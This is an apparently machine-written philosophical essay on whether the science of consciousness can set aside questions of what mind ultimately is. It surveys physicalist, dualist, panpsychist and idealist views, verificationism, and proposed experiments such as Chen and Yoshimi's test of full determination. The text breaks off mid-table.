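# Can the Science of Consciousness Set Aside the Question of What Mind Ultimately Is?

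## What would be set aside, and what would be left to study?

The science of consciousness is a field of psychology and neuroscience that studies experience and its connection with the brain. It took its present form after 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the brain activity that goes with experience, and new brain imaging methods were making that search practical. Philosophers have disagreed for much longer about whether experience is a physical process, something over and above the physical, or perhaps an ingredient of everything physical. Many scientists and philosophers think the field can set this dispute aside. They argue that no experiment could settle it and no scientific theory needs the answer.

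"Consciousness" can mean being awake, being aware of oneself, or being able to take in information and reason about it. The dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, a formula that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. There is something it is like to have a toothache or to see red. A phone camera also responds to red light, but hardly anyone supposes that it experiences red. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), a review of the field, separates what consciousness feels like from what it does, such as making information available for speech and planning. It adds that researchers have so far studied what consciousness does more than what it feels like, probably because that is easier.

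Whether a toothache is itself a physical event in the nervous system is a metaphysical question, because it concerns what experience ultimately is. Researchers who set metaphysics aside give up only questions of this kind. They can still ask when experience occurs, for example whether a patient under anaesthesia feels anything, or why someone sees a briefly flashed word on one trial and misses it on the next. They can also ask which systems have experience at all, where the doubtful cases include newborn babies, fish, flies and computers.

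### What a pain is, on each view

Physicalists hold that experience is nothing over and above the physical, but "physical" is hard to define. If it means whatever present-day physics describes, physicalism is false, because present-day physics is incomplete and its two main theories contradict each other. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism excludes nothing, because for all anyone knows a finished physics will include immortal souls. Philosophers call this Hempel's dilemma. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, avoids it by requiring that the finished physics be roughly continuous with today's and not include consciousness among its basic ingredients.

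Identity theorists are physicalists who think pain is a particular kind of brain event, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Their stock example is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, but this is only a placeholder. As Mørch notes, C-fibre firing looks more like a precursor of pain than pain itself.

Functionalists think pain is whatever state does the job of pain, which is, very roughly, to alert a creature to bodily damage and get it to avoid more. Nerve cells do that job in humans, but if something else did it in an insect or a robot, then on this view the insect or robot would be in pain too. An identity theorist and a functionalist can therefore disagree about whether the robot is in pain while agreeing that experience is physical.

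Illusionists deny that anything has phenomenal consciousness in the philosophers' sense. They accept that people have states that make them wince, complain and pull away, and they will call these states pains. But they deny that the states have the further felt quality people seem to find when they attend to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* discusses this denial under the older name of eliminativism. It includes the reply that nobody has to define consciousness as something beyond all function, so one could reject that definition without denying that consciousness exists.

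Dualists hold that a pain is something over and above the activity in the nerves. Interactionist dualists add that nerve activity causes the pain, that the pain helps to move the hand, and that without it the hand would have done something else. This conflicts with the causal closure of the physical, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, anyone who traced the hand's movement back through muscle, nerve and brain would never reach a gap that only something non-physical could fill. Epiphenomenalists are dualists who accept closure and so deny that the pain has any physical effect. On their view, the brain produces both the pain and the movement.

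The philosopher David Chalmers defends what he calls naturalistic dualism. On this view, experience is a basic feature of the world, like gravity and electromagnetism, and fundamental laws of nature tie it to physical processes. A pain is a non-physical state that occurs whenever a brain meets the conditions those laws specify, though the view does not involve souls.

Panpsychists think experience exists throughout the physical world, so that even an electron may have a very simple form of it. They think a human pain derives from these simple experiences, which somehow combine in a brain. Most panpsychists do not think every object is conscious. For example, a table might be made of conscious particles but feel nothing itself.

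Idealists reverse the physicalist picture. Subjective idealists such as George Berkeley hold that reality fundamentally consists only of consciousness, and that physical things are in some sense illusory. On this view, a pain is part of basic reality and the nerve fibres are derivative.

### The hard problem and the pretty hard problem

In 1995 Chalmers called the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all the "hard problem". He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining what minds do, such as telling colours apart, remembering and reporting. The easy problems can take decades to solve, but researchers know that a solution would identify the mechanism that performs the function.

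The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the usual pattern of explanation with the gene. The first step is conceptual analysis, which identifies a gene as the unit of hereditary transmission. Laboratory work then showed that regions of DNA play that role, so genes are regions of DNA and nothing is left to explain. Chalmers argues that the first step is missing for experience, because no description of what pain does captures what "pain" means. His evidence is that one can conceive of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human but without experience. If "pain" meant "the state that does such and such", a zombie in that state but without pain would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and it does not seem to be one. Functionalists reply that this appearance is misleading. Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, so they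 accept a gap in human understanding but not in nature.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a more modest target in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), his critique of integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. He accepted that no scientific theory could solve the hard problem and asked instead for a theory that tells which physical systems have experience, based only on their physical organisation. He called this the "Pretty-Hard Problem" and said he knew of no philosophical reason why it should be unsolvable. He also warned that people who want to dismiss the hard problem cannot both call it meaningless and announce that neuroscience is about to solve it.

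A solution to the pretty hard problem would be a bridging principle, a general rule for which physical or functional conditions go with experience. An example, whether or not it is true, is "Whenever a brain makes a piece of information available to most of its subsystems at once, the subject experiences it." Physicalists would read such a rule as an identity, an account of what experience is. Dualists would read it as a law of nature linking two different things, and panpsychists as the condition under which small experiences combine into a larger one. Illusionists would have to reword it to be about the states that people take to be experiences.

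It is less clear how anyone would check the rule. Aaronson (2019) noted in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that there is no independent "consciousness-meter". In the earlier essay, he suggested testing a theory against common sense on the easy cases, where people are conscious and rocks are not, and only then applying it to octopuses and foetuses. But a theory could pass this test and still be wrong about every case that common sense doesn't settle.

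### A contrast experiment

Most laboratory work studies something even narrower, the neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). An NCC is the minimal brain activity jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience. The definition specifies minimal activity because the activity of the whole brain is no doubt sufficient for seeing a face, but most of that activity has nothing to do with faces. To find the relevant activity, experimenters compare two situations that differ in experience and in as little else as possible.

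Binocular rivalry supplies such a pair. The experimenter shows one picture to a participant's left eye and an incompatible one to the right, say a face and a house. The participant sees the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend, although neither picture changes or moves. They hold down one key while they see the face and another while they see the house, and a scanner or a set of electrodes records their brain activity. Afterwards the experimenter sorts the recording by key and compares the two sets. The light reaching the eyes was the same in both, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Any such difference corresponds to the change in what the participant reported seeing.

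Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026) report in *Illuminating consciousness* that recent work has traced the rivalry to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, which would place the competition early in visual processing. They also describe visual masking, in which a second image that follows within about 50 milliseconds keeps the participant from reporting the first, though the first image still influences what the participant does next. Masking studies have led many researchers to think that seeing requires signals to travel back from higher areas to the visual cortex, as well as forward.

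However, the comparison also picks up the brain activity involved in noticing that the picture has changed and deciding which key to press. Some experimenters therefore drop the keys and infer what the participant sees from involuntary signs such as pupil size. According to Murray and colleagues, studies without reports tend to point to the back of the cortex and studies with reports to the front, but even studies without reports may not remove every process that follows seeing. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of the difference in brain activity is the correlate itself.

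Suppose they agree, and activity in some region R turns out to be the minimal activity sufficient for seeing the face. An identity theorist will say that this activity is the experience. A functionalist will say that seeing the face consists in the role this activity plays, and that silicon might play it as well. An illusionist will say that R is where the brain produces the conviction that there is an inner picture. Chalmers's kind of dualist will say that a law connects the activity to the experience. An epiphenomenalist can add that activity in R caused the key press and the experience had no part in causing it, while an interactionist can hold that R is where brain and mind act on each other. A panpsychist can say that R is where simple experiences combine into the experience of seeing the face.

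Idealists can also interpret the rivalry recording. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, recounts William James's suggestion that the brain might transmit thought without producing it. A prism does not make the colours it separates, yet they disappear if the prism is broken. Similarly, damage to R could abolish the sight of the face even if R only transmitted it. The recording is compatible with this view, whether or not it is likely. It shows that two things vary together, which could be because they are one thing, because one produces the other, or because one transmits the other.

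Physicalists answer that identity explains such correlations more simply than any alternative does. That argument relies on simplicity, not on anything in the recording. But this one case does not show that every possible finding would fit every view equally well. An interactionist who accepts the result about R must still hold that there is a physical difference somewhere that physical causes do not account for, and an experimenter might at least look for such a difference.

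### How divided opinion is

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey put the question to philosophers around the world who publish in English. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 completed it, so the figures may over-represent people who enjoy such surveys. Among those who answered the question about mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned toward physicalism, 32.1 per cent favoured non-physicalism, and 15.9 per cent gave some other answer. About a thousand also answered a finer question, on which they could endorse more than one view:

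| View of consciousness | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% |
| Other | 22.7% |

No single position comes near a majority. Yet 62.4 per cent said that there is a hard problem of consciousness, almost twice the share who favoured non-physicalism, so many physicalists evidently think so too. They may reconcile the two views by holding that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which was the most common answer about zombies, at 36.5 per cent. Another 24.4 per cent thought zombies possible, and 16.4 per cent thought them inconceivable.

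The best figures on scientists' views come from *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022). It analysed answers from 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists and psychologists, and only about a fifth were philosophers. Of the respondents, 67.5 per cent said that explaining all functional and behavioural properties would definitely or probably leave something out. A similar share, 67.3 per cent, also said that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness is possible.

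At least a third of the respondents must have given both majority answers. They may not have contradicted themselves, since someone can think that an account of what the brain does would leave out experience but an account of its biology would include it. Francken and colleagues also concede that some respondents could have taken the question about what is left out to ask whether consciousness depends on a particular material, and others whether it has a function at all. Their figure is therefore weak evidence that two-thirds of the field believe in a hard problem, and even weaker evidence that they reject physicalism.

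## What is the argument for setting the metaphysical questions aside?

The binocular rivalry recording fitted every main view of what experience is, and many researchers expect the same of any other finding about the brain. They conclude that a theory of consciousness should not include such a view at all. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Rival views of what experience is predict the same observations.
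2. Science can investigate a claim only if its truth would make a difference to what someone could observe.
3. A claim that science cannot investigate adds nothing to a scientific theory.
4. So a scientific theory of consciousness should leave out claims about what experience is.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a toothache is nerve activity or a non-physical state that accompanies it. If they expect the same scans, the same complaints and the same relief from aspirin, no dentist or neuroscientist can find out who is right. Knowing the answer also wouldn't help anyone predict or treat a toothache.

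The argument depends most on premise 1, the only premise specifically about consciousness. Someone could accept the other premises and still think that experiments will one day decide between physicalism and dualism. The neurologist Tobias Wagner-Altendorf defends a strong form of premise 1 in *Philosophy and neuroscience on consciousness* (2023), a letter to a neurosurgical journal. He finds it hard to name any philosophical position that data have ruled out. For example, he thinks physicalism and epiphenomenalism fit equally well with global neuronal workspace theory, on which consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the front and upper back of the brain.

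An epiphenomenalist can accept that consciousness occurs whenever broadcasting does, but not that consciousness *is* broadcasting. Both parties can therefore accept the theory only if its identity claim is removed, as the argument recommends. Also, the fact that no experiment has separated these views does not show that none could, though the philosophers Chen and Yoshimi have argued in detail that findings from cognitive science are largely neutral.

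Premise 3 is more questionable than it seems, because "adds nothing" is ambiguous. A claim might add nothing to a theory's predictions but still add something to its explanations. Someone who wants to know why brain activity comes with experience may care about an answer even if it doesn't change any predictions.

### Leaving out experience itself

The argument sets aside only the question of what experience ultimately is, whereas behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for several decades, left out experience as well. In 1913 John Watson proposed that psychologists stop talking about consciousness and study how stimuli lead to responses. A strict behaviourist who ran the rivalry experiment would record that the participant pressed one key and then the other, but would not treat the key presses as reports of seeing anything.

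The philosopher John Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, objected to a later version of this policy. He had found several authors who advised scientists to define consciousness in measurable terms and set aside "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Searle replied that conscious states are entirely felt states, so someone who removes the feeling and studies the rest is no longer studying consciousness. Elsewhere he compared studying the brain without consciousness to studying the stomach without digestion.

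His complaint does not apply to a researcher who wants to know when people see red and declines only to say whether seeing red is physical. In practice, though, it is easy to go from setting aside what the experience of red is to ignoring the experience itself, which a laboratory may find convenient. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth found that researchers have mostly studied what consciousness does.

Searle himself did not set the metaphysical question aside. He thought everyone already knows that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain. Idealists and many dualists would dispute that.

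### Postponing the question

People who want to set the question aside have very different reasons. The mildest is that it should wait. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that every natural science takes certain data for granted. He thought psychologists should take for granted that thoughts and feelings exist, that a physical world exists, and that the thoughts and feelings know that world. Once psychologists have found which thoughts and feelings go with which conditions of the brain, in his view, they can go no further as natural scientists.

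James therefore kept two popular theories out of his psychology. Spiritualists explained thoughts as the work of a soul, and associationists explained them as compounds of simpler ideas. James allowed that the results of both theories might be true, and he did not call either untestable. He objected to metaphysics that was "fragmentary, irresponsible, and half-awake", and thought it spoiled both philosophy and science when psychologists brought it into their work without noticing. He thought someone would eventually have to examine psychology's assumptions, but guessed that success might be centuries away. Yet within a decade he was lecturing on a metaphysical suggestion of his own, that the brain transmits thought.

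In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) thought it fruitless to attack the hard problem directly. They proposed to find the neural correlates of consciousness first, then explain those correlates in causal terms, and only then return to the redness of red, which they hoped would be clearer by that point. For tactical reasons, they also left emotion and self-consciousness for later and concentrated on vision in primates.

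Their wording is less neutral than their plan. In their definition, a correlate "gives rise to" some aspect of an experience, and they wrote of neural activities that produce perceptions. An idealist could use their results but would have to reword those sentences.

Postponing the question requires only a weak form of premise 1. It is enough that nobody can test the rival views at present and that useful work can go on meanwhile. Hoping that the question will become easier is a bet, and the history of science offers precedents on both sides. Searle points out that nobody could explain electromagnetism within Newton's mechanics, or life within nineteenth-century chemistry, until better theories came along. The philosopher Thomas Sturm (2012), in *Consciousness regained?*, gives a less encouraging example. Mathematicians spent several hundred years looking for a general formula to solve equations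 of the fifth degree and higher before discovering that no such formula is possible using only arithmetic and roots. Betting on future science is not a compelling argument, as Sturm says, but neither is betting against it.

### Doing without an answer

A stronger claim is that the theory does not need an answer at any stage, whether or not there is one. Many nineteenth-century scientists worked on roughly this basis. Their position, which they called psychophysical parallelism, was that mental events are correlated with events in the nervous system. The historian Michael Heidelberger (2003), in *The Mind-Body Problem in the Origin of Logical Empiricism*, credits its non-Cartesian form to Gustav Fechner, a German physicist turned philosopher. According to Heidelberger, it was the most popular solution to the mind-body problem among physiologists, psychologists and philosophers of the time.

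Fechner's own experiments show how much one can do with a correlation. His colleague Ernst Weber had found that the smallest change people notice is a fixed proportion of what they already have. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 4 grams more to notice a change from 200. Fechner assumed that each just noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. A small increase in sensation is then proportional to the increase in the stimulus divided by the stimulus, and adding up the steps gives

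S = k log(I / I₀),

where S is the strength of the sensation, I the strength of the stimulus, I₀ the weakest stimulus the person can detect, and k a constant that depends on the sense in question. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation.

A physicalist and a dualist can both use this equation. Fechner himself believed that mind and matter are one thing under two aspects, and that plants have souls, but researchers can measure how well people judge weights without sharing these beliefs. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first well-known laboratory of experimental psychology, explicitly separated psychology from metaphysics. According to *Wilhelm Wundt's epistemology and methodology* (Fahrenberg, 2012), he accepted parallelism "only as a general heuristic principle" and refused to base psychology on a metaphysical soul. In his philosophical books he leaned toward idealism.

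Wegener (2009), in *Psychophysical Parallelism*, finds the rule in a wide range of thinkers, including the physicist Ernst Mach, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson and Sigmund Freud. This variety suggests that the rule didn't commit its users to much. But in Wundt's version, mental and neural processes run in parallel without acting on each other, which an interactionist cannot accept. To be neutral, the rule would have to be limited to the claim that the two vary together.

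Chalmers (2004) offers a modern plan of this kind in *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* Researchers would first find the neural correlates of consciousness. Next they would look for general principles linking features of brain activity with features of experience, so that they could predict some of what an organism experiences from its neurophysiology. In the end they might infer a few simple bridging principles that hold for every conscious system. Dualists could read these principles as laws and physicalists could read them as identities. "For many purposes", he writes, the science can stay neutral between them.

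The last stage of the plan is somewhat harder to keep neutral between metaphysical views. Chalmers expects scientists to treat something about the link between brain and experience as basic, as physicists treat their most fundamental laws. An identity theorist has no reason to expect this, just as someone who knows that lightning is an electrical discharge needs no further law of nature to connect the two. Physicalists can therefore look for simple and general principles, as Chalmers does, but will disagree with him about whether those principles are fundamental.

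The neuroscientist Anil Seth gave the approach its best-known slogan in *The hard problem of consciousness is a distraction from the real one* (2016), which distinguishes a "real problem" from both the hard problem and the easy ones. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth's theory of consciousness* (2021) summarises it, the real problem is to explain, in terms of mechanisms in the brain and body, why an experience has the properties it has, such as why a visual scene seems spread out in space while a smell does not. This is a larger task than finding correlates, and it includes the felt quality of experience, so Searle's complaint does not apply to it.

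Seth is a physicalist, but much of this programme doesn't depend on physicalism. An epiphenomenalist who thinks that laws connect brain states with experiences could accept that differences between brain mechanisms account for the differences between sights and smells. It is less clear that, on this view, the mechanisms *explain* the differences without those laws, as a physicalist may think they do.

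### "We will not know"

Some people think the question is a good one but that nobody will ever answer it. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, a lecture from 1872, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that consciousness will remain inexplicable however far science advances. He imagined people with "astronomical knowledge" of a brain. They would know the position and motion of every part, and could calculate its future as astronomers calculate the movements of the planets. They would understand a dreamless sleeper completely. But when the sleeper began to dream, they would see only that certain atoms had moved, and would not understand why an image came with the movement.

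His reason was that motion can only produce more motion or be stored as energy. Since energy is conserved, the physical account of the brain is complete without mentioning the dream. He ended with the word "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we will not know".

Du Bois-Reymond thought that if someone reassembled every atom of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon, the copy would have Caesar's sensations and memories too, so he was not trying to leave open the possibility of a soul. He also thought it simplest to suppose that anyone who understood what matter is would understand how it can feel. But he thought nobody could become clear about this, so dwelling on it was pointless.

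This argument differs from the numbered one and supports a different conclusion. Even if an experiment refuted dualism, du Bois-Reymond's ideal observers would still not understand why those atoms go with that image. Sturm separates the question of whether experiences are identical with brain states from the question of whether anyone can explain experiences in physical terms. "Ignorabimus" is a reason to give up on such an explanation, but it leaves open whether physicalism is true, and perhaps even whether people could have good grounds for believing it.

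In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026), the cognitive scientist Bradley Love puts more than this beyond the reach of science. Love argues that scientific findings must be open to any observer, whereas experience exists from the point of view of one subject. Love therefore calls the hard problem a "category error", not a scientific problem that better tools could solve, and compares it with the meaning of life. Researchers can survey when people find life meaningful, but they will not learn from the survey what the meaning of life is. Similarly, they can study the neural correlates of experience and its loss under anaesthesia without learning what experience is. In Love's view, they also cannot establish scientifically whether a given animal or machine has experience.

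That last step would remove the pretty hard problem from science along with the metaphysical one, and it does not seem to follow. Searle had distinguished two senses of "subjective". His back pain is subjective in that it exists only because he feels it, but it is an objective fact that he has it. Love can reply that nobody else can check this fact. Yet Love accepts the study of anaesthesia as good science, and its researchers have only reports, behaviour and recordings from which to judge when experience stops. If such evidence is good enough for a surgical patient, the privacy of experience cannot by itself rule out evidence about a fish's experience, although that evidence may be far weaker.

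Love also builds physicalism into the definition of science by allowing no causes outside the natural order. This definition rules out interactionism before anyone has done an experiment. It may be reasonable, but it doesn't leave the metaphysical question open.

### A question without a meaning

Rudolf Carnap thought du Bois-Reymond had conceded too much. Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of claims that no experience could bear on. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928) he imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They will agree on whether it is there and on its height and shape. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain exists independently of any mind and the idealist denies it. Carnap held that no possible experience could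 count for either claim, and concluded that neither was factual.

He treated the relation between mind and body in the same way. He thought science could investigate which brain processes go with which experiences, but that the question of what lies behind the correlation was a pseudo-problem, with no unknown fact to discover.

Even Carnap's friend Herbert Feigl, another member of the Vienna Circle, later broke the ban by defending an identity theory of mind. Heidelberger traces that theory through Feigl's teacher, Moritz Schlick, to a version of psychophysical parallelism, so a position that many scientists had used as a working rule helped produce one of the main metaphysical views.

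Murray Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar position by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought many philosophical problems arise when people misunderstand their own language. Shanahan criticizes Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures how far the whole influences the parts while the parts keep their separate functions. Tononi and Koch infer from the theory that a conventional computer would experience nothing even if it simulated a human brain neuron by neuron.

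Shanahan imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons, one at a time, with digital simulations that do the same job. By assumption his behaviour does not change, so the replacement goes on defending Tononi's theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. Shanahan thinks the replacement would give up the theory before he gave up the claim to be conscious.

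In another version, someone tortures Tononi while the simulation is running and then restores his biological neurons. According to his theory, he felt nothing. Shanahan proposes offering him 10,000 dollars to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before he is switched back. If Tononi believed the theory, he would expect to earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept the offer.

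Shanahan wants both sides to stop giving accounts of what experience is, so he does not conclude that functionalism is the true one. He argues that a theory of consciousness should specify the conditions under which people ascribe consciousness to something. If a theorist writes "Consciousness is x", the word "is" should be "metaphysically weightless", an abbreviation for "We say something is conscious when x". Integrated information could then be a useful measure, including in the clinic, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether a kind of machine that nobody had yet encountered was conscious.

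People naturally object that they know of their own experience directly, whatever anyone ascribes to them. Shanahan answers that someone who says "I am conscious" is presenting themselves, not making a report. He compares them to a magician who steps out of a box and shouts "Ta da!" It would make no sense for the audience to demand proof. Echoing Wittgenstein, Shanahan says that experience in itself is not a nothing, but not a something either, and that scientists need neither affirm nor deny it.

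On Shanahan's view, it is hard to say what makes an ascription of consciousness correct. He agrees that people can get it wrong. They might think a talking mannequin is conscious, and for coma patients he recommends looking inside the head and testing responses until doubts are settled. But suppose a hospital's staff investigate thoroughly, agree that a patient feels nothing, and operate without an anaesthetic. Most people would say that the staff might still be mistaken, and that if they are, the patient is in pain. A theory of when people ascribe consciousness does not obviously account for that possibility. The torture story depends on it too, because people who refuse the money do so because they think the torture may really hurt, not because they wonder what others will say about them. Shanahan could answer that the refusal only expresses an attitude toward one's future self. Even so,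 accepting his position would mean giving up much more than a theory about the nature of pain.

### What makes a difference to observation?

Carnap relied on the principle of verification, according to which a statement that is not true by definition has meaning only if some experience could show whether it is true. Most philosophers have abandoned this principle. It is not true by definition, and it is hard to see what experience could verify it. Its defenders could call it a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", but then someone who rejects the proposal makes no mistake.

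The principle also excluded too much. Nobody can verify that all copper expands when heated, because nobody can heat all copper. A. J. Ayer therefore loosened the principle in 1936. He counted a statement as meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies some observation that those premises do not imply on their own. Every statement passes this test. For example, "Pain is non-physical" and the premise "If pain is non-physical, this page is white" together imply that the page is white, which neither implies alone. Ayer accepted the objection and tightened his definition, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version still counted almost any statement as meaningful.

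These failures count against Carnap's claim that the metaphysical question has no meaning, but they do not refute premise 2, which concerns only what science can investigate. For example, there may be truths about galaxies so distant that their light will never reach Earth, but astronomers cannot investigate them. The premise also does not require that people observe the thing itself. Searle notes that scientists study electrons and black holes although nobody can observe them. They do so through their observable effects.

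The trouble with Ayer's definition returns in another form, because scientific claims rarely imply any observation by themselves. *Physics and science* (Paillusson and Booth, 2020) illustrates this with Uranus, which in the early nineteenth century was not moving as Newton's law of gravitation predicted. The prediction also assumed that there were only seven planets. Its failure showed that the law or some other assumption was false, but astronomers could not tell which by logic alone. They kept the law, looked for an eighth planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet again, but this time the law was wrong.

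Experiments on consciousness also test claims in combination. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, points out that researchers bring to every such experiment a rule for telling when someone is conscious, such as trusting what people report, and that the experiment does not test this rule. The sensible version of premise 2 therefore counts a claim as open to investigation if it makes a difference to observation when joined with assumptions that scientists have independent reason to accept. A version that required each claim to predict something on its own would rule out most of science, while one that allowed any added premise would not rule out any claim.

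Paillusson and Booth would be more generous. They argue that scientists often make an undecidable question decidable by adding principles for which they have no empirical justification. For example, one can describe the solar system with either the sun or the Earth at rest, and the relative positions of the bodies are the same, so those positions can't show which of them moves. Copernicus decided by appealing to simplicity. Newton later combined his laws of motion with four rules of reasoning and concluded that the planets go round the sun. But Newton's additions also led to predictions that could have failed, such as the return of Halley's comet.

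Their other main example is from quantum mechanics. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that the theory describes the world incompletely, and for decades this looked like a matter of philosophical taste. Then John Bell added an exact assumption, roughly that nothing done in one place can instantly affect what happens in another. He used it to derive a limit on how closely distant measurements can agree. Quantum mechanics predicts that some measurements will exceed the limit, and in the 1980s Alain Aspect's experiments found that they do.

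According to Paillusson and Booth, this led to the view that quantum mechanics is complete and that uncertainty is part of nature. The experiments do not establish that view. They refuted a combination of claims but did not rule out others, including David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions but can affect one another at a distance. Similarly, an experiment might refute an interactionist's claim about exactly where and how the mind moves the brain without settling the disagreement between identity theorists and epiphenomenalists.

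Paillusson and Booth think most familiar views of consciousness have too little content to test. A soul that acted on the body might disturb the conservation of energy, but a physicist who measured the disturbance could attribute it to unknown physics. Panpsychism makes no predictions without further principles. They think functionalism comes closest to a scientific question, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for in a system. They cite integrated information theory as one example, which is odd because, as Shanahan stresses, the theory implies that functionalism is false.

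The principle Paillusson and Booth recommend also answers a different question from what experience is. If scientists assume that a certain function goes with experience, they can find out which systems perform that function and, given that assumption, which are conscious. Identifying the conscious systems is called the pretty hard problem, and solving it would not settle the dispute about what experience is. Paillusson and Booth partly concede this, since they say that a philosophical question remains alongside the scientific ones that people derive from it.

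Premise 2 is therefore defensible in its moderate form, but that form makes premise 1 harder to establish. Physicalism and its rivals would have to make the same predictions whatever well-supported assumptions scientists combined with them, including assumptions nobody has thought of yet. Agreement between the theories taken alone is not enough, because alone they predict hardly any observations.

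## Could any experiment tell physicalism from its rivals?

The rivalry recording fitted every main view of the mind, but other correlations might not. Interactionists also expect the mind to affect physical events, such as whether a nerve cell releases its chemical transmitter. The premise that rival views predict the same observations may therefore be true of only some views.

### Same brain, same experience

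Chen and Yoshimi begin their case for neutrality with an asymmetry in the correlations between brain and experience. Brain activity can change while experience stays the same, but they know of no law by which experience changes while the brain stays the same. If a sound grows louder very slowly, the brain activity it causes presumably grows too, but the listener notices nothing until the change passes a threshold. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' brains directly in the 1930s, the current had to reach a minimum strength before the patient responded.

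The simplest rule that would produce this pattern is what they call full determination. People in exactly the same physical state have exactly the same experience. One can write this as

M = f(P),

where P is a person's complete physical state, M is their complete experience at that moment, and f is a function. A function gives only one result for each input, so one physical state cannot go with two experiences. But it can give the same result for many inputs, so many physical states can go with one experience. It follows that experience never changes unless the brain changes at the same moment.

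Under probabilistic determination, the physical state fixes only how likely various experiences are, and the likely ones all resemble one another. Two people in the same state would then probably have similar experiences, but one might see a plain red apple and the other an apple with a few specks of the wrong colour.

Physicalists have reason to accept full determination, because if an experience is nothing over and above brain activity, the same activity must bring the same experience. Chalmers's naturalistic dualist can accept the rule too, as a law of nature. Zombies would break the rule, but on this view they could exist only in a world with different laws.

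Idealists need a longer explanation. Chen and Yoshimi imagine a neuroscientist, Edith, who reads questions to someone in a scanner. For an idealist like Berkeley, the scanner, the brain on the screen and the participant's answers are all things Edith experiences. Full determination then describes a regularity among her experiences. Whenever two participants appear to her to be in the same brain state, they also appear to report the same feeling.

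Probabilistic determination suits dualists who think a separate mind exchanges signals with the brain. The signals might be noisy, or a decision might occur in the mind slightly before it reaches the brain, in which case the mind would briefly change without the brain. Such dualists could accept full determination only if something guaranteed that mind and brain always changed together.

This is why Chen and Yoshimi call cognitive science "mostly" neutral. Every main view is compatible with one rule or the other, so they think correlations will never settle the dispute. But the views do not fit both rules equally well, so evidence for one rule would slightly favour some views.

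### A tone in a quiet room

They also suggest how to get such evidence. A participant sits in a quiet room and repeatedly reports whether they hear anything. Usually they report silence, but occasionally they report a tone, although there was no sound and the experimenter found no relevant activity in their auditory cortex. If full determination is true, these reports must come from errors, perhaps because the participant was bored or the equipment missed something. If only probabilistic determination is true, some of the reports may be correct, because the same brain state that usually comes with hearing nothing can occasionally come with hearing a tone.

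Suppose, for illustration, that the experimenter runs 1,000 silent trials and knows from other tasks that this participant answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Errors alone should then produce about 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 reports of a tone. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 20 by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. Chance could therefore easily produce a count of 23, but 45 would be more than five standard deviations too high, and chance would produce a count at least that high only about once in a million such experiments.

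So 45 reports would show that the known error rate does not explain them, but not that experience had differed without any difference in the brain. A scanner averages over many neurons at each point, so it could easily miss a small burst of activity that made the participant hear a tone. A defender of full determination can always suppose that there was an undetected physical difference, because no brain is ever in exactly the same physical state twice. A count of 20 would not refute probabilistic determination either, since cases where experience differs and the brain does not might be too rare to show up in 1,000 trials.

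The error rate is also a problem. To measure how often people wrongly report a tone, an experimenter needs trials on which they certainly hear nothing, but the dispute is about whether people hear nothing on silent trials. The experimenter could instead measure how often people press the left key when told to press the right one, but that rate may not apply to listening for faint sounds.

Chen and Yoshimi admit that the experiment would be complex and noisy. If it showed that two people in exactly the same physical state can differ in experience, physicalism as most philosophers understand it would be false, because it requires every difference in experience to involve a physical difference. Showing that physical states fully determine experience would settle much less. It would count against the view that minds exchange noisy signals with brains, but it would be compatible with physicalism,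 idealism and naturalistic dualism.

### Six explanations of one correlation

Even if full determination is true, one can ask why it is true. Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, sets out a menu of six explanations for the correlation between an experience and its neural correlate, and matches each to a view of the mind:

| Explanation of the correlation | View that accepts it |
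|---|---|
| The brain activity causes the experience | Naturalistic dualism |
| The experience causes the brain activity | Some other forms of dualism |
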